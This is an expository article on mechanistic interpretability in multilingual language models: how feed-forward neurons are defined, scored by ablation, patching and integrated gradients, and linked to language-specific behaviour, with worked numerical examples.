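# Attributing transformer feed-forward neurons to language-specific behaviour in multilingual models

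## Feed-forward neurons and differences between languages

A multilingual language model is a neural network that has learned from text in many languages and handles all of them with one set of weights. Its behaviour can still depend on the language of the prompt. For example, such a model will usually continue "Paris is the capital of" with "France", but it may give another answer if பாரிஸ், the Tamil spelling of Paris, replaces the first word and the rest stays in English. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) illustrates its test of factual consistency with prompts of this kind.

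Feed-forward neurons are one place to look for the cause. A mid-sized model has several hundred thousand of these small computing units, and researchers have devised many ways to score them and find which scores change with the language. Tracing the Tamil error to particular neurons would mean identifying a limited set of them, showing that they behave differently on the Tamil-script prompt, and, hardest of all, showing that this difference is why the model did not answer "France". The term also needs defining, because the literature uses "neuron" for several different things.

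### From a prompt to the next token

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Tokenization already affects languages unequally. Ai and colleagues give the example of "Tokyo", which has one meaning as a single token but begins with an ambiguous piece if the tokenizer splits it into "To" and "Kyo". Words in scripts that are rare in the training text tend to split into more tokens, so the Tamil version of the Paris prompt may well be longer than the English one, and the two cannot always be compared token by token. Both versions end with the token "of", and the model predicts the next word from that position.

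The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Both parts compute an update and add it to the token's vector, so each token carries a running sum, called the residual stream, through the stack. Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that, because the updates add up, the output of one component can influence any component after it, even many layers later. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with every token in its vocabulary to give each one a score (a logit), then converts the scores into probabilities.

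Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it compares a query vector with the key vectors of the tokens available to that token, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of those tokens' value vectors. Attention has to move information about Paris to the position of "of" before the model can answer. These keys and values are different from the key and value vectors of a feed-forward neuron, which the next paragraphs describe. The feed-forward part processes each token separately.

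### Plain and gated feed-forward layers

In its plain form a feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = f(xK)V$$

Here $x$ is the token's residual-stream vector after a rescaling step, $K$ and $V$ are weight matrices, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function that acts on each number separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. Writing the same formula as a sum brings out the individual units:

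$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Each term of the sum is one neuron. Its key vector $k_i$, a column of $K$, determines when it activates. The more closely $x$ aligns with $k_i$, the larger $x \cdot k_i$ is. The resulting activation $a_i$, a single number per token, scales the value vector $v_i$, a row of $V$, before that vector is added to the residual stream. The names come from interpreting the layer as a memory that stores values under keys.

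Most current models use a gated form instead:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xG) \odot xU\big)V$$

Here $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(g) = g/(1+e^{-g})$. According to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), Llama and OLMo have this form, and Gemma differs only in using GELU, a similar curve, instead of SiLU. In this form, each hidden unit has two input vectors, a column $g_i$ of $G$ and a column $u_i$ of $U$. Its activation is the product of a gate value, $\mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot g_i)$, and a second projection, $x \cdot u_i$.

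SiLU nearly equals its input when the input is large and positive. It dips a little below zero for moderately negative inputs and fades towards zero for very negative ones. The second projection can take either sign. Four made-up cases show what follows:

| Gate input | Second projection | Gate value | Product | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 | adds the value vector |
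| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 | subtracts it |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 | subtracts it weakly |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 | adds it weakly |

A gated neuron can push the output in opposite directions in different contexts, as Gerstner and Schütze stress, and a positive gate value does not determine which direction it pushes.

Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units, or neurons, in each of its 32 feed-forward layers, for a total of 458,752. Each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 weights, so the feed-forward layers account for about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion weights. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports about 352,000 neurons in the 7B model of the older LLaMA-2 family and 2.29 million in the 70B model.

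### Three meanings of "neuron"

Tang and colleagues take the gate value as the neuron's activation and call the neuron active when that value exceeds zero. Li and Subramani instead use the product, which multiplies the value vector. A plain layer has only one candidate, the output of the non-linear function, and *Sharing Matters* (2024), which describes the layer in key and value notation, uses that. In a gated layer, the choice makes a large difference. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares both quantities over seven languages and finds that the gate value is positive about 25% of the time and the product about 50%, so a rule that counts positive values will select different neurons depending on which quantity it uses.

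The size of a neuron's gate response matters as well as its sign. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing large positive gate responses makes trained models worse. Counting only whether neurons activate cannot detect this kind of change.

Some authors define a neuron by its weights. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, count any single row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in the attention matrices. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, count each column of the feed-forward matrices. In a gated layer, this splits a hidden unit into a column of $G$, a column of $U$ and a row of $V$. Setting any of the three to zero has the same result, since it removes the unit's entire contribution, and Zhao and colleagues use this fact for $U$ and $V$ to speed up their calculation. If each of the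 three counts as a neuron, the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B would hold 1,376,256 neurons, before adding any from attention. The 0.13% of neurons that Zhao and colleagues deactivate and the 1% that Tang and colleagues deactivate are therefore percentages of different populations.

Here, "feed-forward neuron" means the hidden unit, which has one activation value per token and is the better basis for comparison. It is still necessary to check whether each method's score comes from the gate value or from the product.

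### Which behaviours differ

Output language is the easiest difference to see. Tang and colleagues mention that LLaMA-2 tends to answer Chinese questions in English. Fluency is harder to isolate. They put the same open-ended questions to LLaMA-2 (70B) in several languages and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. Chinese answers averaged 4.30 and Japanese answers 2.86, but these grades reflect both the quality of the language and the quality of the content. For factual recall, as in the Paris example, Ai and colleagues found less agreement with English in languages that resemble it less.

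The remaining behaviours relate more to values and communities. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with its translation. It might stereotype a social group more strongly in one language than in another. Cultural knowledge covers what a model knows about a community's food, customs or holidays, and whether it shows more of that knowledge when asked in the community's own language.

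Neuron scores suit some behaviours better than others. A fact can end in a single token, such as "France", and a researcher can trace that token's probability back through the model. A refusal extends over a whole reply, so researchers must first choose a number to represent it, perhaps the probability of a typical opening word. That choice limits how good the score can be.

### Activation, contribution and need

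Three questions about a neuron are easy to confuse: when it activates, what it contributes to an output, and whether the behaviour depends on it.

Text and a record of activations are enough to determine when a neuron activates, but not how it affects the model's output. For example, a neuron that activates on nearly every Tamil-script token and on no English token may merely respond to Tamil letters, and its value vector may have no bearing on whether the model predicts "France" or another country.

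A neuron's contribution depends on its activation, its value vector, and what all the later layers do with that vector once it is in the residual stream. The contribution is also specific to an output. A neuron can raise the probability of "France" without affecting whether the model answers in English, so an attribution score means little without the output it was computed for.

To say that a model needs a neuron is to make a claim about what would happen without it. Le and Li build their method on the difference between need and activity ("Activation does not imply functional necessity"), but a neuron can also contribute to an output without being needed. For example, two neurons may both push the model towards "France" when either would be enough. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare such arrangements to an OR gate, and cite a case in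 which backup components made up for about 70% of what a removed component had been contributing. A neuron can thus matter a good deal in normal operation and look unimportant when a researcher removes it. Removal can also make a neuron look language-specific when it is necessary for handling text of any kind. Removing such a neuron will ruin the Tamil prompt along with everything else, so a test of need for one language has to include other languages.

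Attribution on one prompt may also fail to identify the neurons behind a general behaviour. Li and Subramani ranked the neurons of five models on 1,000 prompts from each of six tasks, none of them multilingual, and kept the top 10% for every prompt. The neurons selected for at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of only about 4% of each prompt's selection, with either of two attribution methods. Removing these recurring neurons lowered accuracy on most tasks, so they were not noise. But only about 16% of the recurring neurons that either method found for a task were found by both. A list of neurons for the Paris prompt may therefore be of little use for a prompt about Berlin, and another attribution method may produce a different list.

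### Ablation, patching and negative log-likelihood

To test whether a neuron is needed, researchers change its activation while the model runs. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which removes the neuron's term from the sum that forms the layer's output. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for most neurons. If a neuron's activation stays near 5 on every token, later layers have adapted to that constant contribution, and removing it may harm performance for reasons unrelated to the information the neuron carries.

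Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a dataset, which removes the variation but keeps the constant part. The result depends on the dataset. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, for instance, replaces the gate values of a language's neurons with their average over the other languages, to test what happens when those neurons behave as though the text were not in the target language. The result also depends on where the replacement is made. Setting a gate value to zero makes its product with the second projection zero, but fixing it at its average still lets the product vary with that projection.

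Activation patching replaces activations in one run of the model with activations from another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Copying them from a run on the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" keeps the landmark fixed and picks out the parts that deal with the language. For the Paris prompts, one could copy a few neurons' activations at "of" from the English run into the Tamil-script run. If the model then answers "France", those activations were sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the reverse direction tests whether the English run depends on them, and the two experiments can give different results.

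*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against overinterpreting a successful patch. A changed output shows that the patched components can shift the behaviour on average. It does not show that the behaviour depends on them, and other components might have shifted it equally well. Patching in both directions gives stronger evidence, though still not conclusive, and every such result holds only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

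The damage also needs a measure. For single facts one can watch the probability of the correct answer. For a language as a whole, a common choice is negative log-likelihood (NLL), the model's average surprise at the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$ of a real text:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A model that gives every actual next token a probability of 1/4 has an NLL of 1.39. If an ablation lowers those probabilities to 1/8, the NLL rises to 2.08. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is $e^{\mathrm{NLL}}$ and would rise from 4 to 8 here. Tokenizers cut languages into pieces of different sizes, so the raw NLLs of Tamil and English are not directly comparable, and researchers usually look at the rise within each language. That rise is an average over ordinary text, so an ablation could erase the fact about Paris while barely raising the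 NLL, or raise it a lot by ruining the model's Tamil spelling while leaving the fact intact.

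## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

To interpret the damage from zeroing a neuron, we need to know roughly what its term, $a_i v_i$, contributed to the layer's output. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that a neuron's key vector detects a pattern in the text so far, and its value vector promotes tokens that tend to follow that pattern. Most later work builds on this account.

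The account rests on a resemblance to an older design, the neural memory. A neural memory holds pairs of key and value vectors, compares the input with every key, and returns a weighted average of the values:

$$\mathrm{MN}(x) = \sum_i p_i v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{x \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{x \cdot k_j}}$$

Attention also computes a weighted sum of values, but it derives its keys and values from the prompt, whereas a feed-forward layer's keys and values are learned in training and then fixed. The attention weights $p_i$ are normalised to sum to one, so one can rise only if others fall. Feed-forward activations are not normalised this way, so each $a_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$ depends only on the input $x$ and its own key $k_i$.

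### Two neurons in numbers

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the layer has two neurons, with ReLU as the non-linear function and keys $k_1 = (1, 1)$ and $k_2 = (1, -1)$. At the last token of "Paris is the capital of", let $x = (2, 1)$. Its dot products with the keys are 3 and 1. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so these are also the activations. A softmax memory would turn the same products into weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

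Suppose another text gives $x = (-2, 1)$. The products are −1 and −3, so ReLU sets both activations to zero and the layer adds nothing. The softmax weights are still 0.88 and 0.12, because they depend only on the difference between the products, so a softmax memory returns something even when no key matches.

The value vectors come next. The model scores a token by taking the product of the final vector with that token's output vector. Let the output vectors be (1, 0) for "France" and (0, 1) for "Italy", and let $v_1 = (0.6, 0.2)$ and $v_2 = (-0.1, 0.5)$. For the Paris prompt, if no other layer follows:

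| | "France" | "Italy" |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the layer | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Neuron 1 adds 3 × its value vector | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Neuron 2 adds 1 × its value vector | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Score after the layer | 3.7 | 2.1 |

If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "France" would rise from 0.73 to 0.83. Without neuron 1 it would be 0.60, and without neuron 2 it would be 0.90. Neuron 1 also adds to the score of "Italy" but makes "Italy" less likely, because "France" gains more. The sign of a neuron's contribution to a token's score therefore does not determine whether that token's probability rises or falls.

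This decomposition is exact, whether or not the keys are interpretable. Each neuron has its own term, which a researcher can scale, remove or trace to the output, so a score per neuron is well defined. Whether the keys match recognisable patterns and the values encode predictions is an empirical question.

### What the keys detect and the values predict

Geva and colleagues tested both halves of the account on a 16-layer English model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 ReLU neurons per layer. They sampled ten neurons from each layer and computed each one's activation on every prefix of every training sentence. (The prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and the whole sentence.) Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most and looked for patterns shared by at least three of those prefixes.

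The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, semantic patterns dominated. A key in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows that shared no wording. A separate test on 1,600 keys gave consistent results. Deleting the last token of a prefix changed the activation more than deleting the first, but the effect was weaker in the upper layers.

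For the values, they multiplied each value vector by the model's output vectors to rank the whole vocabulary, then checked whether the top token was the one that followed the neuron's most activating prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess from a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens. Keys and values in the upper layers are therefore linked, but the top token still failed to match for more than 96% of neurons. The test is strict because it allows only one example and one token. The lower layers may also fail it because ranking the vocabulary this way assumes that they represent tokens in the same form as the last layer.

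Individual neurons rarely determine an output. On 4,000 unseen prefixes, hundreds of neurons per layer (10% to 50%) were active at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value vector in it. When one value vector's top token did match the layer's, it was often a common word such as "the" or "of". The layers combine in a similar way. When a feed-forward layer changes the top token in the residual stream, the new one usually differs from the layer's own top token too.

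### Value vectors as promoters of concepts

A value vector that fails to name the next token may still favour a family of related tokens. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, pursued this idea by splitting a neuron's contribution to the score of a token $w$, with output vector $e_w$, into two factors:

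$$e_w \cdot (a_i v_i) = a_i \, (e_w \cdot v_i)$$

Only the first factor, the activation, depends on the prompt, so the second factor gives each neuron a fixed ranking of the vocabulary.

Annotators read the 30 top-ranked tokens for each of 160 value vectors from the same Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and noted any concept shared by at least four of the tokens. One GPT-2 vector's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the tokens fitted a concept, against 22.7% for random vectors with matching statistics. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. Complete layer outputs were harder to interpret than single value vectors. Leaving aside common words and punctuation, only 11.8% of the top tokens for GPT-2's layer outputs fitted a concept. This supports analysing the layer neuron by neuron, although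 annotators found no concept for nearly two thirds of the tokens from GPT-2's value vectors.

The follow-up also tested whether neurons build a prediction by raising the score of the eventual top token or by lowering the scores of its competitors. In a larger GPT-2, the ten strongest contributions in a layer gave an average score of 1.3 to a token that was taking the lead permanently and 0.1 to a token that was losing it. The leading token is therefore mostly replaced because another token's score rises, not because its own is pushed down. The last layers are an exception, since a small group of value vectors there gives the leading token strongly negative scores.

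An intervention gives some causal support. Geva and colleagues hand-picked ten GPT-2 value vectors that favoured words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. The share of toxic continuations on a set of provocative prompts fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When an automatic toxicity scorer selected the ten vectors instead, the share fell only to 52.7%, so much of the effect depended on which vectors were chosen.

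### From English to a multilingual model

If keys detect patterns, some keys in a multilingual model might detect patterns of only one language. In *Unveiling Multilinguality in Transformer Models*, Bhattacharya and Bojar (2023) looked for such keys, which they call detectors, in XGLM-1.7B. Meta pretrained this 24-layer model on 30 languages. They tested two of these languages, Czech and English, by feeding the model every prefix of every sentence in a set of translated sentence pairs.

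For each prefix, they listed the ten detectors with the highest activations in each layer, then pooled these lists into one set per language and layer. They classed detectors in both sets as multilingual and detectors in only one set as specific to that language. For example, in the first layer, for a sentence pair about Europol, detector 2149 came top for both English and Czech prefixes, detector 3424 only for an English prefix, and detectors 3942 and 200 only for Czech ones.

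The number of Czech-specific detectors dropped in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 15, but the number of English-specific detectors did not. A second experiment used a linear classifier to predict from the activations whether a prefix was Czech or English. The detectors that identified the language were most numerous near the input, and at the higher levels of accuracy their number rose again in the last few layers. Bhattacharya and Bojar concluded that the layers nearest the input and the output are the most language-specific.

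The evidence for that conclusion is weak in places. A single prefix is enough to put a detector in a language's set, so the counts depend on how much text is used. The pattern also disappeared when the list was extended from the top ten detectors to the top 100. Because the study compares only two languages, "Czech-specific" just means "not among the strongest for English", and such a detector might respond equally to Polish. The model was also trained on about 93 times as much English as Czech. Finally, the study measures when neurons activate but doesn't test how they affect the output.

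In their next paper, *Understanding the role of FFNs in driving multilingual behavior in LLMs*, Bhattacharya and Bojar (2024) examined four sizes of XGLM on English, Czech, French, German and Hindi. This time they ranked each layer's neurons by total activation in each language and correlated the rankings. The rankings agreed best in the early layers and less well towards the output, so they called the early detectors multilingual. This matches their earlier finding of language specificity near the output but conflicts with their finding of it near the input.

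Another measure in the same paper gives the opposite result. In three of the four models, the distance between the activations for matching prefixes in two languages shrank with depth, which by the paper's own criterion makes the later detectors more multilingual. The two measures can disagree because distance depends on how large the activations are as well as on which neurons produce them, whereas a ranking keeps only the order. When English was compared with English, using sentences from different test sets, the high correlations were also in the early and middle layers. Some of the fall in correlation towards the output may therefore come from a difference in content. Later work has drawn layer profiles from other activation statistics, and these profiles also depend on the statistic used.

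### Neurons with several meanings

A key vector reduces the whole residual stream to one number, $x \cdot k_i$, so very different texts can produce the same number. The resulting problem is called polysemanticity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives the usual definition, that a neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and the example of an image-classifier neuron that responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

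Language models have such neurons too. In the appendix of the first study by Geva and colleagues, most of the prefixes that activate one key in layer 5 end in the word "press", but some are about pressing a button and others about journalists. *NeuronScope* (2026) separates the texts that activate neuron 2941 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B into several distinct clusters, which a single description of the neuron would not distinguish.

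How common polysemantic neurons are depends on the definition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron in GPT-2 as polysemantic if it is among the 30% with the highest activations for more than one class of text. The lists for positive and negative film reviews overlap by more than 60%. However, two random lists of that length would overlap by 30%, and a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would appear on both. The overlap probably reflects the similarity of the two classes more than unrelated meanings.

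How interpretable a neuron appears also depends on which of its activations are examined. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested how easily the texts that activate one neuron can be told apart from those that activate others. Neurons did about as well as features from a network trained to be interpretable when the test used only the strongest activations, but clearly worse when it used examples from the whole range. A neuron whose strongest activations all come from Tamil text may therefore respond to something different at moderate strength. Tang and colleagues' method counts every positive activation, so it includes these moderate ones.

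Gated neurons have a further source of double meaning. For a large positive gate input, the activation is approximately the product of the two projections:

$$a_i \approx (x \cdot g_i)(x \cdot u_i) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(x \cdot (g_i + u_i))^2 - (x \cdot (g_i - u_i))^2\big]$$

The activation is strongly positive when $x$ points along $g_i + u_i$ and strongly negative when it points along $g_i - u_i$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each gated neuron as two units, one per sign, each with its own effective key. The two units can respond to different text, so reading only the texts with the highest positive activations, as one would for a ReLU neuron, misses the negative unit of a neuron in Llama or Gemma.

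### Token patterns or knowledge

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that it goes too far to conclude that a neuron stores a fact because its key can detect "Paris is the capital of" and its value can promote "France". Earlier work on "knowledge neurons", small sets of neurons that an attribution score links to a fact, had drawn that conclusion.

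They applied the same search to agreement between a determiner and its noun ("those horses", not "that horses"). In BERT, a model that fills in missing words, the search found two neurons. One appeared for every noun paired with "these" or "those". The other appeared for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural modifiers not used in the search, such as "both" and "several", which so far suggests that it is a neuron for grammatical number.

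But the same ablation lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not a plural form but tends to occur with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this to mean that the neuron follows word co-occurrence more than grammar. The ablation also changed few decisions, and the model's accuracy fell by at most 5.2 percentage points across four sets of agreement sentences. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

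A low success rate is weaker evidence than it may seem, because other neurons can compensate for the ablated one. Their tests of a different editing method, ROME, give more direct evidence of what a stored association is. ROME rewrites the weights of a feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new answer, and it succeeded on the edited prompt in over 96% of cases. Yet after an edit that replaced Ottawa with Rome in "The capital of Canada is", GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with Canada. After an edit that made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

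Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which can look like grammar or facts without following the rules of either. One objection is that the model could hold the same fact in several places and the edit reached only one. Either way, the edited weights did not fully account for the model's knowledge of the fact, and a single neuron is an even smaller unit. This applies fairly directly to multilingual models, although Niu and colleagues did not test it. A translation replaces every word of a prompt with a kind of synonym, so an association that does not carry over from "toothache" to "tooth pain" is unlikely to carry over from "Paris" to பாரிஸ்.

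### Neurons against learned features

Many researchers have responded to polysemanticity by no longer using neurons as the unit of analysis. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few "features" from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning. A transcoder also combines a few features from a large set, but it is trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input.

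Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared neurons with learned features from five models on the same benchmark. In one test, a language model reads some of the texts that activate a unit, describes the unit, and then uses the description to predict where else it will activate. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, sparse autoencoder features scored 0.82 and neurons 0.75. Neurons reached 0.81 when only the ten strongest per token counted as active. The same test on a Llama with random weights gave 0.66, so much of each score has little to do with what the model has learned. Autoencoder features did better (0.22 against 0.05) on a harder test of whether removing a few units can separate two correlated concepts, such as gender and profession, though Ye and colleagues found those scores unstable.

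One team member also labelled 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B without knowing which were which, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features. The neurons may therefore be "nearly as interpretable" as the features, but most units of both kinds had no clear pattern. The earlier annotators found a pattern in all 160 keys, but they needed only three matching prefixes out of 25 and were studying a different model.

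In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about factual recall. They removed either selected neurons or selected autoencoder features from Gemma-2 models and measured the relative fall in the probability of the correct answer. Removing the best features produced a fall of about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of removing the neurons, and those features scored about four times higher for interpretability. The neurons also activated on facts unrelated to the ones they had been selected for. However, the best features came from the residual stream after the feed-forward layer, which also contains the output of attention and earlier layers. Features from the feed-forward activations themselves are a fairer comparison, and they still outperformed the neurons. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because removing a feature replaces the model's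 activations with an imperfect reconstruction, which can itself impair the model.

The most recent work gives more support to neurons as units of analysis, provided they are studied in groups. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. They also found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps of reasoning, such as mapping a city to its state. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) likewise searches for groups of neurons behind recurring behaviours.

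Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many learned features have input and output vectors that closely match those of a single neuron. Across 13 transcoders, these features made up about half of all feature activity in the late layers. They were also the ones that reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. Ye and colleagues had found close matches for only 5.7% of neurons, but they used a stricter threshold and looked at a middle layer.

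For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Neuron-like features were much rarer in the early layers, possibly because each neuron there has more meanings. Those layers turn a word's spelling into a representation the rest of the model can use, and Bhattacharya and Bojar's first study found many of its language-specific detectors there. If a model fails to recognise பாரிஸ் as Paris at that stage, the cause may well be spread over many neurons, none of which would stand out in a neuron-by-neuron search.

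## Integrated gradients, knowledge neurons and the gap score

A value vector's fixed ranking of the vocabulary does not measure how much the neuron contributed to "France" on a particular prompt. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) measured this contribution with integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had proposed in 2017 for tracing a prediction back to its inputs. The neurons selected this way are the "knowledge neurons" whose interpretation Niu and colleagues later disputed. Several studies of multilingual models use a variant of the same score.

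### The score for one neuron

The calculation needs one prompt and one answer. Dai and colleagues studied BERT, so their prompts were sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", with the answer "Dublin". They scored the neurons at the position of the blank. Let $\bar w$ be one neuron's actual activation there, and let $P(w)$ be the probability BERT assigns to "Dublin" when we set that activation to $w$ and change nothing else.

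The gradient $P'(w)$ measures how fast the probability rises with the activation. Taken only at $\bar w$, it can mislead. A neuron may have lifted the probability from near zero to near one, where the curve is flat, and the gradient there is almost zero. Integrated gradients instead raises the activation gradually from zero to $\bar w$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by $\bar w$:

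$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar w}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,\bar w\right)$$

The sum on the right is the approximation that Dai and colleagues used, with 20 steps.

Suppose that $P(w) = \sigma(2w - 3)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and that the actual activation is 2. The probability is 0.731 at this activation and 0.047 at zero. The exact integral is 0.684. The 20-step sum gives about 0.70, which is slightly too high because it includes the gradient at the end of the path (0.39) but not the one at the start (0.09). Multiplying the final gradient by the activation, a common shortcut, gives 0.786 because it uses the final gradient for the whole path.

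The exact score is also the difference between the two probabilities, 0.731 − 0.047, and this is no coincidence. Substituting $w = \alpha \bar w$ turns the integral into

$$\int_0^{\bar w} P'(w)\, dw = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

which is the fall in probability after zero ablation. For a neuron moved alone, then, integrated gradients is a roundabout way to compute the effect of removing it, with 20 gradient calculations where ablation needs one extra run. It also inherits the weaknesses of zero ablation with constant activations and backup neurons.

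### One neuron at a time or a whole layer

Gradients save time only when many neurons are scaled together. One backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron in a layer, so scaling the whole layer from zero to its actual activations lets the same 20 passes score all its neurons. Each neuron's score is still its activation times its average gradient. But because the other neurons are now changing too, the scores add up to the effect of zeroing the entire layer and no longer equal the effects of ablating each neuron individually.

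Two made-up layers, each with two neurons with activation 1, show the difference. In the first layer, $P = \sigma(2w_1 + 2w_2 - 3)$, so a high probability requires both neurons. In the second, $P = \sigma(6w_1 + 6w_2 - 3)$, so either neuron is enough.

| | P, both at zero | P, one at zero | P, both active | Score of each, moved alone | Score of each, layer scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.342 |
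| Either enough | 0.047 | 0.953 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 0.476 |

The redundant neurons look unimportant when they are changed one at a time, but when they are scaled together they share the credit and score higher than the neurons in the first layer. The choice of procedure can therefore change the ranking as well as the size of the scores.

The equations in Dai and colleagues' paper scale one neuron at a time, but the running time suggests that their program scaled all the neurons in a layer together. BERT's base version has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so taking 20 steps for each neuron on nine wordings of a fact would require 6.6 million gradient calculations. The paper reports 13.3 seconds per fact on graphics processors of the time, which would mean about half a million calculations a second. Scaling each of the 12 layers as a unit would require 2,160 calculations, or about 160 a second, which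 is far more plausible. If this inference is right, the published scores are not the ablation effects of individual neurons.

In a gated layer, one could scale either the gate value or its product with the second projection, which multiplies the value vector. Both give the same score from a zero baseline. Scaling the gate value with the second projection fixed scales the product by the same factor, so both paths take the model through the same states. This no longer holds when the baseline is nonzero.

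### From scores to knowledge neurons

For each wording of a fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. Some of these neurons presumably handle grammar or particular words, which vary between wordings, so they then kept only the neurons that recurred across wordings. They first required a neuron to appear in 70% of the wordings, then adjusted that threshold in steps of five percentage points until each relation, such as "capital of", averaged between two and five neurons per fact. The overall average of 4.13 is therefore largely a result of this adjustment, not evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

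The experiments covered 27,738 facts and 34 relations, with about nine wordings per relation. Most of the selected neurons were in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. A fact tended to share more than a quarter of its neurons with another fact of the same relation, which is compatible with Niu and colleagues' view that such neurons correspond to patterns of expression.

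The main evidence for knowledge neurons in 2021 came from Dai and colleagues, who changed the neurons' activations. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. The same changes to neurons chosen for high activation alone had almost no effect (−1.47% and −1.27%). This contrast may be the paper's most useful result, because it shows that a neuron's activation can be a poor measure of its contribution.

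The other figures need more caution. The percentages are relative, so a 29% fall would take a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, which may well leave "Dublin" as the top prediction. Some of the fall is also expected, because the method selects neurons by a score closely related to the effect of removing them. The doubling experiment is less circular because the score integrates gradients only between zero and the actual activation, a range that excludes the doubled value.

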